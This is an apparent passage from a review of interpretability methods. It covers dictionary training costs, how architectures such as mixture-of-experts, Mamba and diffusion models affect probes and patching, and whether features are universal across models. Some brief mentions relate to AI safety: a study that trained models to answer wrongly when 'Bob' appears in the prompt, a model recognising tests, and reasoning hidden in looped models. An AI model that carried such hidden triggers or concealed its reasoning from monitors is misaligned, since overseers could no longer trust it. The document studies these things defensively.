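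*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) reports training times for SAEs and several related tools on a more modest setup, a single A100, which is a GPU common in data centres. The paper's own method trains the sparse description at each layer to predict the one at the next, which makes it easier to follow a feature through the network. A cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the model's final output as well as its activations, so every training step has to pass back through the language model. The table gives the training hours for each tool.

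| Tool | GPT-2 Large | Pythia 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 2.1 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| Kaneko and colleagues' method | 3.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 6.2 | 18.2 | 34.4 |
| End-to-end SAE | 8.4 | 24.8 | 50.0 |

The times appear to cover all of a model's layers together, so a dictionary for a single layer would take even less. They are low partly because Kaneko and colleagues used only one billion tokens per model, while each Gemma Scope dictionary was trained on between four and sixteen billion, and partly because the models were small. Training their method on Mistral 7B, with the same billion tokens, took 28.6 hours on eight A100s, or 229 GPU-hours. That is about 19 times as much as for Gemma 2 2B, although Mistral has less than three times as many weights. Some of the difference may come from the overhead of running eight GPUs together. Perhaps because it took so much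 computing, they trained on Mistral only once, instead of five times as they did for the other models, and didn't compare the result with any other method.

Turnover therefore affects some research much more than the rest. A researcher studying how a small model represents sentiment at one layer can train a dictionary overnight, then do the same for the next model. Tracing a circuit from input to output may require tools at every layer, which is why Lieberum and colleagues made a comprehensive suite. After training, researchers still have to find out what the dictionary entries, or latents, mean. The first Gemma Scope had more than 30 million latents, many of them probably duplicates, and each new suite needs its own explanations.

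### Staying with an old model

Researchers don't have to switch to each new model. The weights of a downloaded model don't change, so it is a more stable research subject than any species. The code that runs the model may need updating, but maintaining code is much easier than keeping a colony of animals genetically uniform.

Many researchers keep using older models. Kaneko and colleagues published their paper in November 2026 and tested eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The research group EleutherAI released the Pythia family in 2023 for studying how models develop during training. The newest of the eight dates from September 2024. Google had released a newer Gemma twenty months before the paper came out, so interest in an old model can fade slowly and incompletely.

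Kaneko and colleagues say they chose their models to follow earlier SAE research. This is a good reason if the aim is to compare methods, because a new kind of dictionary may look better simply because it was tested on an easier model. It is a weaker reason to expect the results to hold for the models people use in 2026, since the earlier researchers may have chosen GPT-2 because it was small and available.

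Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, show what can be gained from staying. They didn't train new dictionaries from scratch. They took ones that other groups had released for GPT-2 small, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, and replaced the function σ, which decides which latents are active and how strongly. In most SAEs this function has a fixed form. Yin and colleagues used a ratio of two polynomials instead:

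r(t) = P(t) / Q(t)

Training adjusts the coefficients of P and Q, as well as two numbers that scale the input and output. These add only 20 parameters to a dictionary. The upgraded dictionary starts with the old weights. For one common type of dictionary, whose function passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, the upgraded version initially gives exactly the same results as the old one. For the other two types, the match is close but not exact. Further training adjusts the weights along with the new function, while keeping the average number of active latents steady.

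The upgraded dictionaries rebuilt the activations of all three models more accurately at the same sparsity. Each upgrade took about 4 to 25 minutes on a single consumer GPU. Yin and colleagues could do this because the old dictionaries were still available and because SAEBench, a public collection of dictionaries and tests, had matched versions for comparison. For a newly released model, somebody would first have to train the dictionaries. However, the Google DeepMind team had found reconstruction accuracy to be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

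### What an old model can't show

Biologists also have to decide how far results from one species apply to others. The philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli, in *What's So Special about Model Organisms?* (2011), distinguish an organism's representational scope from its representational target. The scope is the range of other organisms to which researchers expect to extend their results. The target is the set of phenomena they use the organism to study. The signalling system Hedgecock found in *C. elegans* has a very wide scope, because all animals have a version of it. But the worm is unsuitable for studying language, because it has none.

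For a language model, the target is the easier of the two to judge, because researchers can run the model and see whether it does what they want to explain. GPT-2 can continue a sentence and express sentiment, so Kaneko and colleagues could test whether their tools changed the sentiment of its output. But OpenAI didn't train GPT-2 to be a chat assistant, so researchers can't use it to study how a model trained to refuse dangerous requests does so. They also can't use it to find out why Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests. Lieberum and colleagues hoped that Gemma Scope would help with hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), which they describe as problems that arise only with larger models. Google DeepMind included the 27B version in the second suite partly because some behaviours appear only at that scale. Its example was a 27B model that helped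 discover a possible new route for treating cancer, although the suite was not trained on that model.

Scope is harder, because it depends on whether separately trained networks work in the same way. Studying GPT-2 more closely won't reveal whether one of its circuits is common to most transformers or peculiar to a small model from 2019. Ankeny and Leonelli also stress the shared resources around a model organism, such as databases and standard strains. Neuronpedia and SAEBench have begun to provide the equivalent for GPT-2 and Gemma 2. These resources make a model convenient to study, which can keep people working on it after it no longer represents anything they care about.

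A middle course is to choose a capable open model and keep it for several years. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. They scored an average of 8 points lower on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Researchers who study GPT-2 could therefore use a much newer model and still have open weights. Size is a large part of the reason they don't. One strong open model from July 2025, in Alibaba's Qwen 3 series, has 235 billion weights, of which it uses 22 billion for any one token. The largest model that Gemma Scope 2 covers has 27 billion in total. A suite of tools for a model the size of Qwen's would be expensive, but if many groups agreed to study it for five years, they could spread the cost as worm biologists did. The drawback is that newer models would soon do things that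 theirs could not.

### Who can keep a closed model?

Outsiders can't choose to keep using a closed model after its developer retires it. An API normally returns text, while a probe or a dictionary needs activations, so usually only the developer's own staff can use such tools on the model. Some of the most ambitious dictionaries of 2024 were for closed models, including Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Lieberum and colleagues note that this made it harder for other researchers to build on the work. When the developer removes a closed model from the API, outsiders also can't repeat experiments on its behaviour. For example, an independent group that published a test of GPT-5 can't rerun it after the shutdown unless OpenAI makes an exception.

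A developer can keep studying a retired model for as long as it keeps the weights. Without them, nobody can apply the model's dictionary, check an old finding or try a better tool on the model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, but it did not promise to give outsiders access to them. A future Anthropic researcher could use a new method to test the circuit for the capital of Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but an outside researcher who doubted the result would have to ask Anthropic for permission.

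## Which changes of architecture break which methods?

Google DeepMind could reuse its SAE method on Gemma 3 because Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are both transformers with similar parts. A model with a different architecture may lack a part the method depends on. Researchers then have to change the method before they can train anything, or do without the method.

### What each method needs

Probes, steering directions and SAEs depend least on the architecture, because each can work with just a vector from the residual stream. All the designs below keep some form of residual stream.

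The logit lens also reads the residual stream. A language model ends by multiplying its last residual vector by a matrix W, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers apply the same step to a vector h from an earlier layer:

scores = Norm(h) W

where Norm rescales the vector. The result is roughly the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. This works well only if the earlier layers represent likely next tokens in the same way as the last one. The tuned lens relaxes the condition by fitting a correction for each layer, so that Ah + b takes the place of h.

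Other methods depend on particular components. An attention layer contains several heads, and each head computes a query q, a key k and a value v for every token. The head compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to i, then mixes the values accordingly:

w(i, j) = softmax over j of q(i)·k(j) / √d

output(i) = Σ w(i, j) v(j)

Here d is the length of the key, and softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add to one. Researchers can read these weights to see which tokens a head draws on. In attention knock-out, they block a single connection from one token to another and measure how much worse the answer gets.

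A transcoder needs an MLP to imitate. So does Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), at least in its original form, which changes a single fact in a model. Researchers treat a matrix M in an MLP as a memory that turns a vector k for the subject into information about it. They find a vector v that would make the model give a new answer, and add a simple matrix Δ such that

(M + Δ)k ≈ v

After an edit like this, the model might complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England".

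If a new model lacks a part that the method needs, the researcher finds out at once. A part that is there but does a different job is a worse problem, because the method still runs and the result looks normal.

### Shared keys and switching experts

Grouped-query attention only mildly affects methods that study single heads. In the original transformer, every head has its own keys and values. With grouped queries, several heads share one set, which saves memory on long texts. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Each head still has its own attention weights and output, so researchers can read or remove one head as before. But they can't alter its keys or values without affecting the other three heads in the group.

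Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also use grouped queries, so the Gemma Scope dictionaries and Ferrando and colleagues' patching experiments show that several methods still work after this change. *CircuitKIT* (2026) presents a toolkit for finding circuits and lists models with grouped queries among those it supports.

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers cause more trouble, and they are common in widely used models. An MoE layer replaces the MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The output is

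y = Σ g(i) E(i, x)

where E(i, x) is the output of expert i for the input x, and g(i) is its weight, which is zero if the router didn't choose it. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B chooses eight of 256 experts in each such layer, and the 26-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 chooses eight of 128. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, cite models from DeepSeek and OpenAI as further examples.

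Activation patching still works on mixture-of-experts models, but the results are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues explain that a patch at one layer can change which experts later layers use, so the measured effect combines the influence of the patched activation with that of the new experts. Circuits are also harder to find because there are so many possible routes through the experts.

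The switches cause a more serious error in attribution patching, a cheaper substitute for patching. Patching every component takes a separate run for each, so researchers often estimate the effects from derivatives:

effect ≈ gradient × (new activation − old activation)

Estimating a patch's effect from the derivative assumes that the answer changes smoothly. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.51 and 0.49 (invented numbers), and the higher score gets the last of the eight places. A patch that lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02 reverses their order, and the layer then runs a different MLP. The derivative accounts for the small change in the scores but misses the replacement of one expert by another.

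In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in the Qwen and Gemma models. On 158 multiple-choice questions, they swapped experts at up to three layers and compared the predicted and actual changes in the model's preference between two answers. Their main baseline was an improved form of attribution patching that uses second derivatives and recomputes the expert choices at five points along the change.

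On 24 of the questions, they repeated the swaps while forcing later layers to keep their original experts. The baseline's average error fell from 0.0553 to 0.00025 on Qwen, and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma. The swaps' effects kept over 90 per cent of their average size, so the error didn't shrink simply because there was less to predict. Using twenty points instead of five hardly reduced the error. These results are good evidence that expert switches caused most of the error, at least for swaps at the last position of a multiple-choice prompt.

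Xu and colleagues then added an estimate of the switches to the prediction. This reduced the error by 60 to 63 per cent on Qwen, depending on the set of questions, and by 22 to 47 per cent on Gemma. On Qwen, the corrected method found 79 per cent of the five most influential combinations of swaps, compared with 63 per cent for the baseline. Attribution patching is meant to save computation, but the corrected method in its current form uses more than running the swaps directly, so for now researchers might as well run them.

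MoE layers may also make some interpretability work easier. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes for 58 concepts in 12 models, limiting each probe to a few neurons. A single neuron was often enough to identify a concept in MoE models, while ordinary models usually spread the information over several neurons. Neurons corresponded more closely to single concepts in models that used a smaller share of their experts. The researchers then automatically labeled hundreds of whole experts and found some with narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX.

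The comparison gives the experts an advantage, though. Herbst and colleagues tested every expert in every layer and kept the best, which gave the MoE models many more chances to do well than the ordinary ones. They also used only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They acknowledge this and consider it part of how the model works. If labelling whole experts proves reliable, it could replace some of the SAEs that researchers would otherwise have to train for each new model.

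### Models without an attention table

Attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which becomes expensive for long texts. State-space models instead keep a summary of fixed size, the state, and update it at every token. In simplified form:

s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t)

y(t) = C s(t)

Here x(t) is the input at token t, s(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, the update depends on the input, so the state can retain some tokens and lose others. The state mixes everything it retains, and Mamba has no table of weights showing how much each earlier token contributed. Mamba uses one kind of block in place of both attention and MLPs, but each block still adds its output to a residual stream.

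In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested residual-stream methods on Mamba and RWKV, another model with a recurrent state. The closest comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B, a transformer trained on the same collection of text. They made steering directions by averaging the difference in activations between examples that showed a behaviour and examples that didn't. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer, and it had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal in either model.

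Researchers can also add a vector to the recurrent state, which has no direct equivalent in a transformer. Paulo and colleagues added a "use French" vector to RWKV's state once, before the model began to answer, and it wrote a story in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream was slightly more effective than steering either alone, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

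In Mamba, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer, as it does in transformers. The logit lens did badly in the early layers because Mamba uses the same matrix to convert tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end, a design choice that has little to do with recurrence. An early vector still resembles the input token's vector, so the lens mostly returns that token instead of a prediction.

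Paulo and colleagues also trained models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and tested whether the probes could find the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions. The score in the table is the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The anomaly detector combines probe outputs from all layers to tell hard "Bob" questions from hard "Alice" ones.

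| Test | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference-in-means probe | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant probe | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Anomaly detector with logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.84 |

These are averages over eleven tasks, and scores varied far more between tasks than between architectures. The logistic regression probe scored from 0.46 to 0.97 in Mamba and from 0.48 to 0.96 in the transformer. A researcher predicting whether such a probe would work on a new model would learn more from the task than from whether the model was recurrent.

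### Editing a fact in Mamba

Patching and editing are harder tests, because they involve Mamba's own components. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, gave Mamba 2.8B the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", then replaced the name with "Pelé" so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer. They patched activations from the Jordan run into the Pelé run one at a time and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered:

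effect = (p(patched) − p(Pelé)) / (p(Jordan) − p(Pelé))

Across 400 facts, the effect was large at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier researchers had found large effects in the same two places in GPT models. In transformers, MLP outputs matter mainly at the name and attention outputs mainly at the end of the prompt. Mamba has a component that, like attention, matters mainly at the end of the prompt, but none that matters only at the name.

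This left it unclear which matrix to edit. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried ROME on three matrices in every layer, using 2,000 invented facts. All three worked in some early or middle layers, and the output matrix, which produces what a block adds to the residual stream, worked best. Another matrix seemed a natural counterpart to the MLP because its effect was concentrated at the name. However, edits to it failed suddenly in some middle layers. ROME carried over, but finding the right place to edit took a systematic search.

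Attention knock-out carried over less well. Mamba mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state, so the researchers couldn't remove only what one token had received from another. Instead, they replaced a token's contribution with an average value, which hid the token from all later positions at once. This showed that information about the subject moves to later tokens around layers 43 to 48. It couldn't isolate what the final token does with that information, because the tokens in between had lost it too. Sen Sharma and colleagues mention other researchers who derived attention-like tables from Mamba's updates, so the attention table that Mamba lacks may be partly recoverable.

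Later researchers have kept using the same methods. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports SAE and patching experiments on Mamba, but found few features that matched a transformer's. A method can run on both architectures and still produce different findings on each.

### Hybrids

Large models are more likely to mix recurrent layers with attention than to abandon attention altogether. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes two examples: Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and the 7B Olmo Hybrid, in which most attention layers have given way to Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention. In its simplest version, linear attention adds each token's key and value to a matrix and multiplies the matrix by the current query:

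S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

output(t) = S(t) q(t)

The matrix stays the same size however long the text is. Gated DeltaNet also lets old entries fade and corrects entries that a new one should replace.

Attention methods still work on the attention layers of a hybrid model, but they cover less of the computation. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), linear attention helps to build the query in these models and ordinary attention does the lookup. This fits the finding in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) that retrieval failed without the attention layers. The attention weights would correctly show which token the model retrieved, but a researcher would have to study the linear layers too to find out why the model retrieved that token.

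In hybrids, a method built for attention heads can also run without errors on similar-looking components but give worse results. One such method uses function vectors, which are steering directions computed from the outputs of certain attention heads. Each represents a task the model has picked up from examples in the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) extends the method to hybrids by treating the heads in the state-space (Mamba) layers as if they were attention heads. When the task was to recall facts from training, steering through the attention heads clearly improved performance, while steering through the Mamba heads helped only slightly. When the model had to use information in the prompt, steering through the Mamba heads made performance worse.

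### Diffusion and loops

An ordinary language model writes one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in varying order. Barez and colleagues point out that many interpretability studies measure behaviour by the next token, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a harmful request. A diffusion model produces several tokens in one step, so researchers have to choose another measure. They also have to specify the step at which they read an activation, because the activation at a given position changes as the model fills in the text.

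Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, adapted SAEs to two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. The SAE architecture stayed the same, but they had to choose between training on masked and unmasked positions, and tried both. To steer the models, they added a direction at each of 30 steps. They scored the results by how much more the intended concept appeared, with a smaller adjustment for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, the better Dream SAE scored 0.38, compared with −0.02 for Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size. In one middle layer, Qwen was slightly ahead, 0.14 to 0.11. Dream was steered repeatedly while it revised the whole text, which may explain some of its advantage.

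One standard test of an SAE became harder to interpret in Dream. Researchers usually replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and treat the resulting rise in prediction error as a measure of what the SAE missed. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations in Dream's early layers sometimes lowered the error. A low error in those layers doesn't necessarily mean the SAE captured everything, since the SAE may have removed something that was hurting the model.

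Looped transformers pass their vectors through the same layers several times before producing a token. A researcher has to specify a loop as well as a layer and a position, and an edit to one matrix takes effect on every loop. Many current models reason by writing out intermediate steps that people can read, but *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) presents a theoretical construction in which one written token stands for several steps and the rest remain in hidden vectors. Researchers would then need interpretability tools to recover the steps they could previously read in the text.

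Lens methods haven't worked well so far for finding hidden reasoning steps in looped models. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for the intermediate results of arithmetic problems in Huginn-3.5B, a looped model, using the logit lens and a variant that first passes the hidden vector through the model's final layers. It found little sign of them, and the readings depended heavily on the layer and the lens. Either the model doesn't reason in hidden steps or the lenses can't detect them. The first explanation is plausible, because extra loops barely improved Huginn's answers, and it did much worse than models that write out their steps.

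Huginn, Dream and LLaDA are mainly research models. Developers of leading closed models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders can't be sure how common these designs are in closed models.

### Keeping the software running

Even when a method needs no change, its software may need updating. TransformerLens, a widely used library, contains its own version of each architecture, written so that every part has a standard name. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, points out that someone has to write a new version for each architecture, and that the values it computes may differ slightly from the original model's. TransformerLens has still come to support more than 200 architectures, according to *CircuitKIT*. But only six of CircuitKIT's own 13 methods for finding circuits had been tested on several model families, and the other seven had been run only on GPT-2.

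A model can also break TransformerLens's assumptions without having a new architecture. Reward models, which developers use in training, score an answer instead of predicting a token. According to *reward-lens* (2026), TransformerLens assumes throughout that a model outputs a score for each token in its vocabulary, so reward models needed their own library.

NNsight attaches to the code that developers release through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, instead of rewriting each model, so it works on a new model as soon as that code exists. But the same part can have different names in different models, and Hugging Face can change the code at any time. After version 4.54 of its Transformers library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned their activations directly instead of inside a list-like container. Many experiments then gave wrong results without an error message. For example,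 code that took the first item in the container could now select the first text in a batch.

Dumas wrote nnterp to add standard names to NNsight and to test each model as it loads. The tests check, for instance, that attention weights add up to one and that an intervention changes the output. They caught the version 4.54 problem on the first day, but they can't catch everything, and access to attention weights still depends on variable names inside Hugging Face's code. In 2025 nnterp supported more than 50 models, including several with MoE layers, but it couldn't yet read the router's scores, which researchers need in order to see an expert switch.

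### How general are the methods?

In the comments on a critique of interpretability research by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, a reader asked whether the field would become obsolete if something replaced transformers. The reply was that some methods don't depend on the type of model and others have close analogues. For example, ROME was specific to transformers, but causal tracing and rank-one edits were more general ideas. Sen Sharma and colleagues' results support this for both causal tracing and rank-one edits, and Paulo and colleagues' results support the broader claim for methods that use the residual stream.

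The reply is too optimistic about the analogues. Mamba's substitute for attention knock-out can't cut an individual connection, the corrected form of attribution patching takes more compute than the experiment it was meant to avoid, and the Mamba heads in hybrids didn't act like attention heads. Changes of architecture cause the most trouble for methods that trace how a model reaches an answer, and Gao's goal of fully understanding networks depends on those methods. A developer who only needs a probe or a steering direction for the next model has less reason to worry about its architecture.

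The table shows which methods work unchanged, which need adapting and which have no counterpart. An asterisk marks an entry that was inferred from the model's design, not tested directly. The Mamba column applies only to pure state-space models, because hybrids keep some attention layers and usually have MLPs or experts as well.

| Method | Grouped queries | Mixture of experts | Mamba | Diffusion | Looped |
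|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | unchanged | adapted inside experts | unchanged | adapted* | adapted* |
| Steering directions | unchanged | unchanged* | unchanged | adapted | adapted* |
| SAEs | unchanged | unchanged* | unchanged | adapted | adapted* |
| Logit and tuned lenses | unchanged | unchanged* | unchanged | adapted* | adapted, with inconsistent readings |
| Activation patching | unchanged | adapted to separate out expert switches | adapted | adapted* | adapted* |
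| Attribution patching | unchanged* | adapted, at a higher cost than patching | unchanged* | adapted* | adapted* |
| Attention knock-out | unchanged* | unchanged* | no exact counterpart | adapted* | adapted* |
| Transcoders | unchanged | adapted* | no counterpart, as there is no MLP | adapted* | adapted* |
| ROME | unchanged* | adapted* | adapted | adapted* | adapted* |

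## Do different models learn the same features?

A method that works on a new model may still produce different findings from those it produced on the old one. How many of the old findings carry over depends on whether separately trained networks represent the same features and connect them in the same way. Universality is the hypothesis that they do.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that analogous features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This was one of its three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The evidence came from image classifiers. Four well-known networks with different designs all had curve detectors, which are neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. All four also had neurons that respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, which seem to help a network find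 the edges of objects.

Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. Two neurons can respond to many of the same pictures but detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. They wrote that researchers would ideally characterize several features thoroughly, show that those features form in many models, and check that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

They also wrote that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". If the truth were in between, some lessons would carry over, but researchers would have to relearn the rest for each model.

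### Geometry, features and circuits

The results that people cite for universality concern three kinds of similarity, and each would let a researcher reuse something different.

Two models have similar geometry if they arrange the same inputs in a similar way. For example, both might place a sentence about Paris closer to one about Rome than to a recipe, even if their individual activation values are unrelated. A researcher might then be able to fit a single map between the models' activations and use it to transfer steering directions and probes, as several groups have tried to do.

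A more specific claim is that the models have matching features, meaning that a feature in one model has a counterpart in the other that is active on the same text. If so, the researcher would still have to find the counterpart, but would know what to look for and could reuse the label from the old dictionary.

Two models with the same features have the same circuits only if those features are connected in the same way. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for Dallas led to those for Texas, which led to those for Austin. Another model could have features for all three places but have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin, and the explanation for Claude would then be wrong for that model. Similarly, the neuron ASH has the same function in two worm species but connects to different neurons in each.

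### A transformer and a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for matching features in the transformer Pythia 160M and a Mamba model with 130 million weights. Both models were trained on the Pile, a collection of text, and split text into the same tokens, so the comparison changes the architecture while keeping the data much the same.

They trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba, each with 24,576 latents. Then they ran a million tokens of web text through both models and recorded how active each latent was at each token. For every latent i in Pythia, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent j with the most similar activity:

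ρ(i) = max over j of E[(v(i) − μ(i)) (v(j) − μ(j))] / (σ(i) σ(j))

Here v(i) is the activation of latent i at a token, μ(i) and σ(i) are its mean and standard deviation, and E is the average over all tokens. The fraction is the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 when two latents rise and fall together throughout the text and 0 when their activity has no linear relation.

The average ρ over Pythia's latents was 0.74, which is hard to interpret on its own. Each Pythia latent had 24 × 24,576 = 589,824 candidates in Mamba, and the best of so many may correlate fairly well by luck. But SAE training starts from random weights, so even two SAEs for the same model won't match perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search on two easier comparisons. In one, they used a second Pythia model trained from another seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. In the other,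 they retrained only the SAEs.

| Pythia compared with | What differs | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Pythia from another seed | SAE training, the model's initial weights and the order of its data | 0.76 |
| Mamba | all of these and the architecture | 0.74 |

The differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves:

1 − 0.81 = 0.19 with only the SAE retrained

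0.81 − 0.76 = 0.05 more with the model retrained

0.76 − 0.74 = 0.02 more with the architecture changed

All three scores depend on the choice of text, the size of the dictionaries and how simple the features are. Subtracting one score from another removes most of these effects. The differences suggest that changing the architecture lowered the score only slightly more than training any new model would, and that most of the shortfall from a perfect match arose even when the model stayed the same. Individual latents show the same pattern. More than 60 per cent of Pythia's latents matched about as well in Mamba as in the other Pythia model.

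The subtraction has limits. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so the search in Mamba had twice as many candidates, which may have inflated its score. Wang and colleagues also searched in the other direction, from Mamba to Pythia, and report that their conclusion held. An unreliable SAE could also hide a real difference between the models, because the comparison leaves out any feature the SAEs miss. A developer who replaces a model usually changes its data and size too, so a gap of 0.02 is a poor estimate of what a researcher loses when Gemma 3 replaces Gemma 2.

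The matching latents tended to be at the same relative depth. A latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers would most likely have its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. This helps a researcher who has found something in one model decide where to look in the next.

Individual neurons matched much less often. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between neurons in Pythia's MLPs and their nearest equivalents in Mamba. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal even across transformers of the same design trained from different seeds. Superposition would explain this, because two models can represent the same features but mix them differently in their neurons. A finding about a particular neuron in a language model is therefore unlikely to apply to the next model, but a finding about a feature might.

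### Why simple features match best

More than 30 per cent of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Wang and colleagues read examples and found that most of these latents were very simple, active on individual tokens such as a punctuation mark, a digit, a prefix or a particular word. Latents that tracked a broader theme usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. GPT-4o rated each latent's complexity from its ten most activating passages, and its ratings showed the same trend.

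Both models receive the percentage sign as an input token, so each can detect exactly when it is present. A theme such as legal argument has no exact boundary, so features for that theme may reasonably cover different text in the two models.

The correlation also penalizes differences in strength. Suppose a latent in each model is active on the same two tokens of a long text and on nothing else. In one model the activations are 4 and 1, and in the other they are 1 and 4. Because the averages are close to zero, the correlation is approximately

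(4 × 1 + 1 × 4) / (4² + 1²) = 8/17 ≈ 0.47

The two latents activate on exactly the same tokens, yet their correlation is in the middle of the range for complex features. Two latents for different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies, could have the same correlation. A low correlation therefore doesn't establish that the second model lacks the feature. For complex features, someone still has to read the passages or, better, test what happens when the latents are switched on or off.

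### Retraining the dictionary

Wang and colleagues' score of 0.81 for the same model may make SAEs look more reproducible than they often are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia 160M, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

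They compared the directions of the latents instead of their activity. An algorithm paired every latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They did this once for the encoder and once for the decoder. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two directions) of at least 0.7.

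By this standard, the two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for the same Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Many of the unshared latents were meaningful. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted the latent's activity well in an automatic test. Its closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A researcher who had trained only the second dictionary might have concluded that Pythia had no feature for these citations.

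The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies matched latents differently. Wang and colleagues let several latents match the same partner and compared their activations, while Paulo and Belrose required one-to-one matches and compared directions. The type of SAE also matters. Wang and colleagues used SAEs with a sparsity penalty on the sum of activations, and Paulo and Belrose found that these agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared between seeds in GPT-2.

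Longer training made dictionaries agree more, but larger dictionaries agreed less. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete inventory of a model's features, because the usual way to find more features is to train a larger dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

If retraining an SAE on the same model recovers only 42 per cent of its latents, a 40 per cent match with a different model is not evidence that the models differ. A researcher can guard against this mistake by training two dictionaries on each model and comparing those first, although that doubles the amount of training. Another option is to train one dictionary for several models at once. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) does this after converting each model's activations into a common form. On the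 same input, any two models had about 24 of their 32 active latents in common.

### A second Mamba comparison

A more recent paper, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), makes a much stronger claim. It compares a Mamba model of the size used in the earlier study with a smaller transformer, Pythia 70M, and reports that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's latents aligned strongly with one in Pythia.

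They ran ten million tokens of Wikipedia through both models and noted only whether each latent was active, however weakly. For two latents, they divided the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was:

J = both active / at least one active

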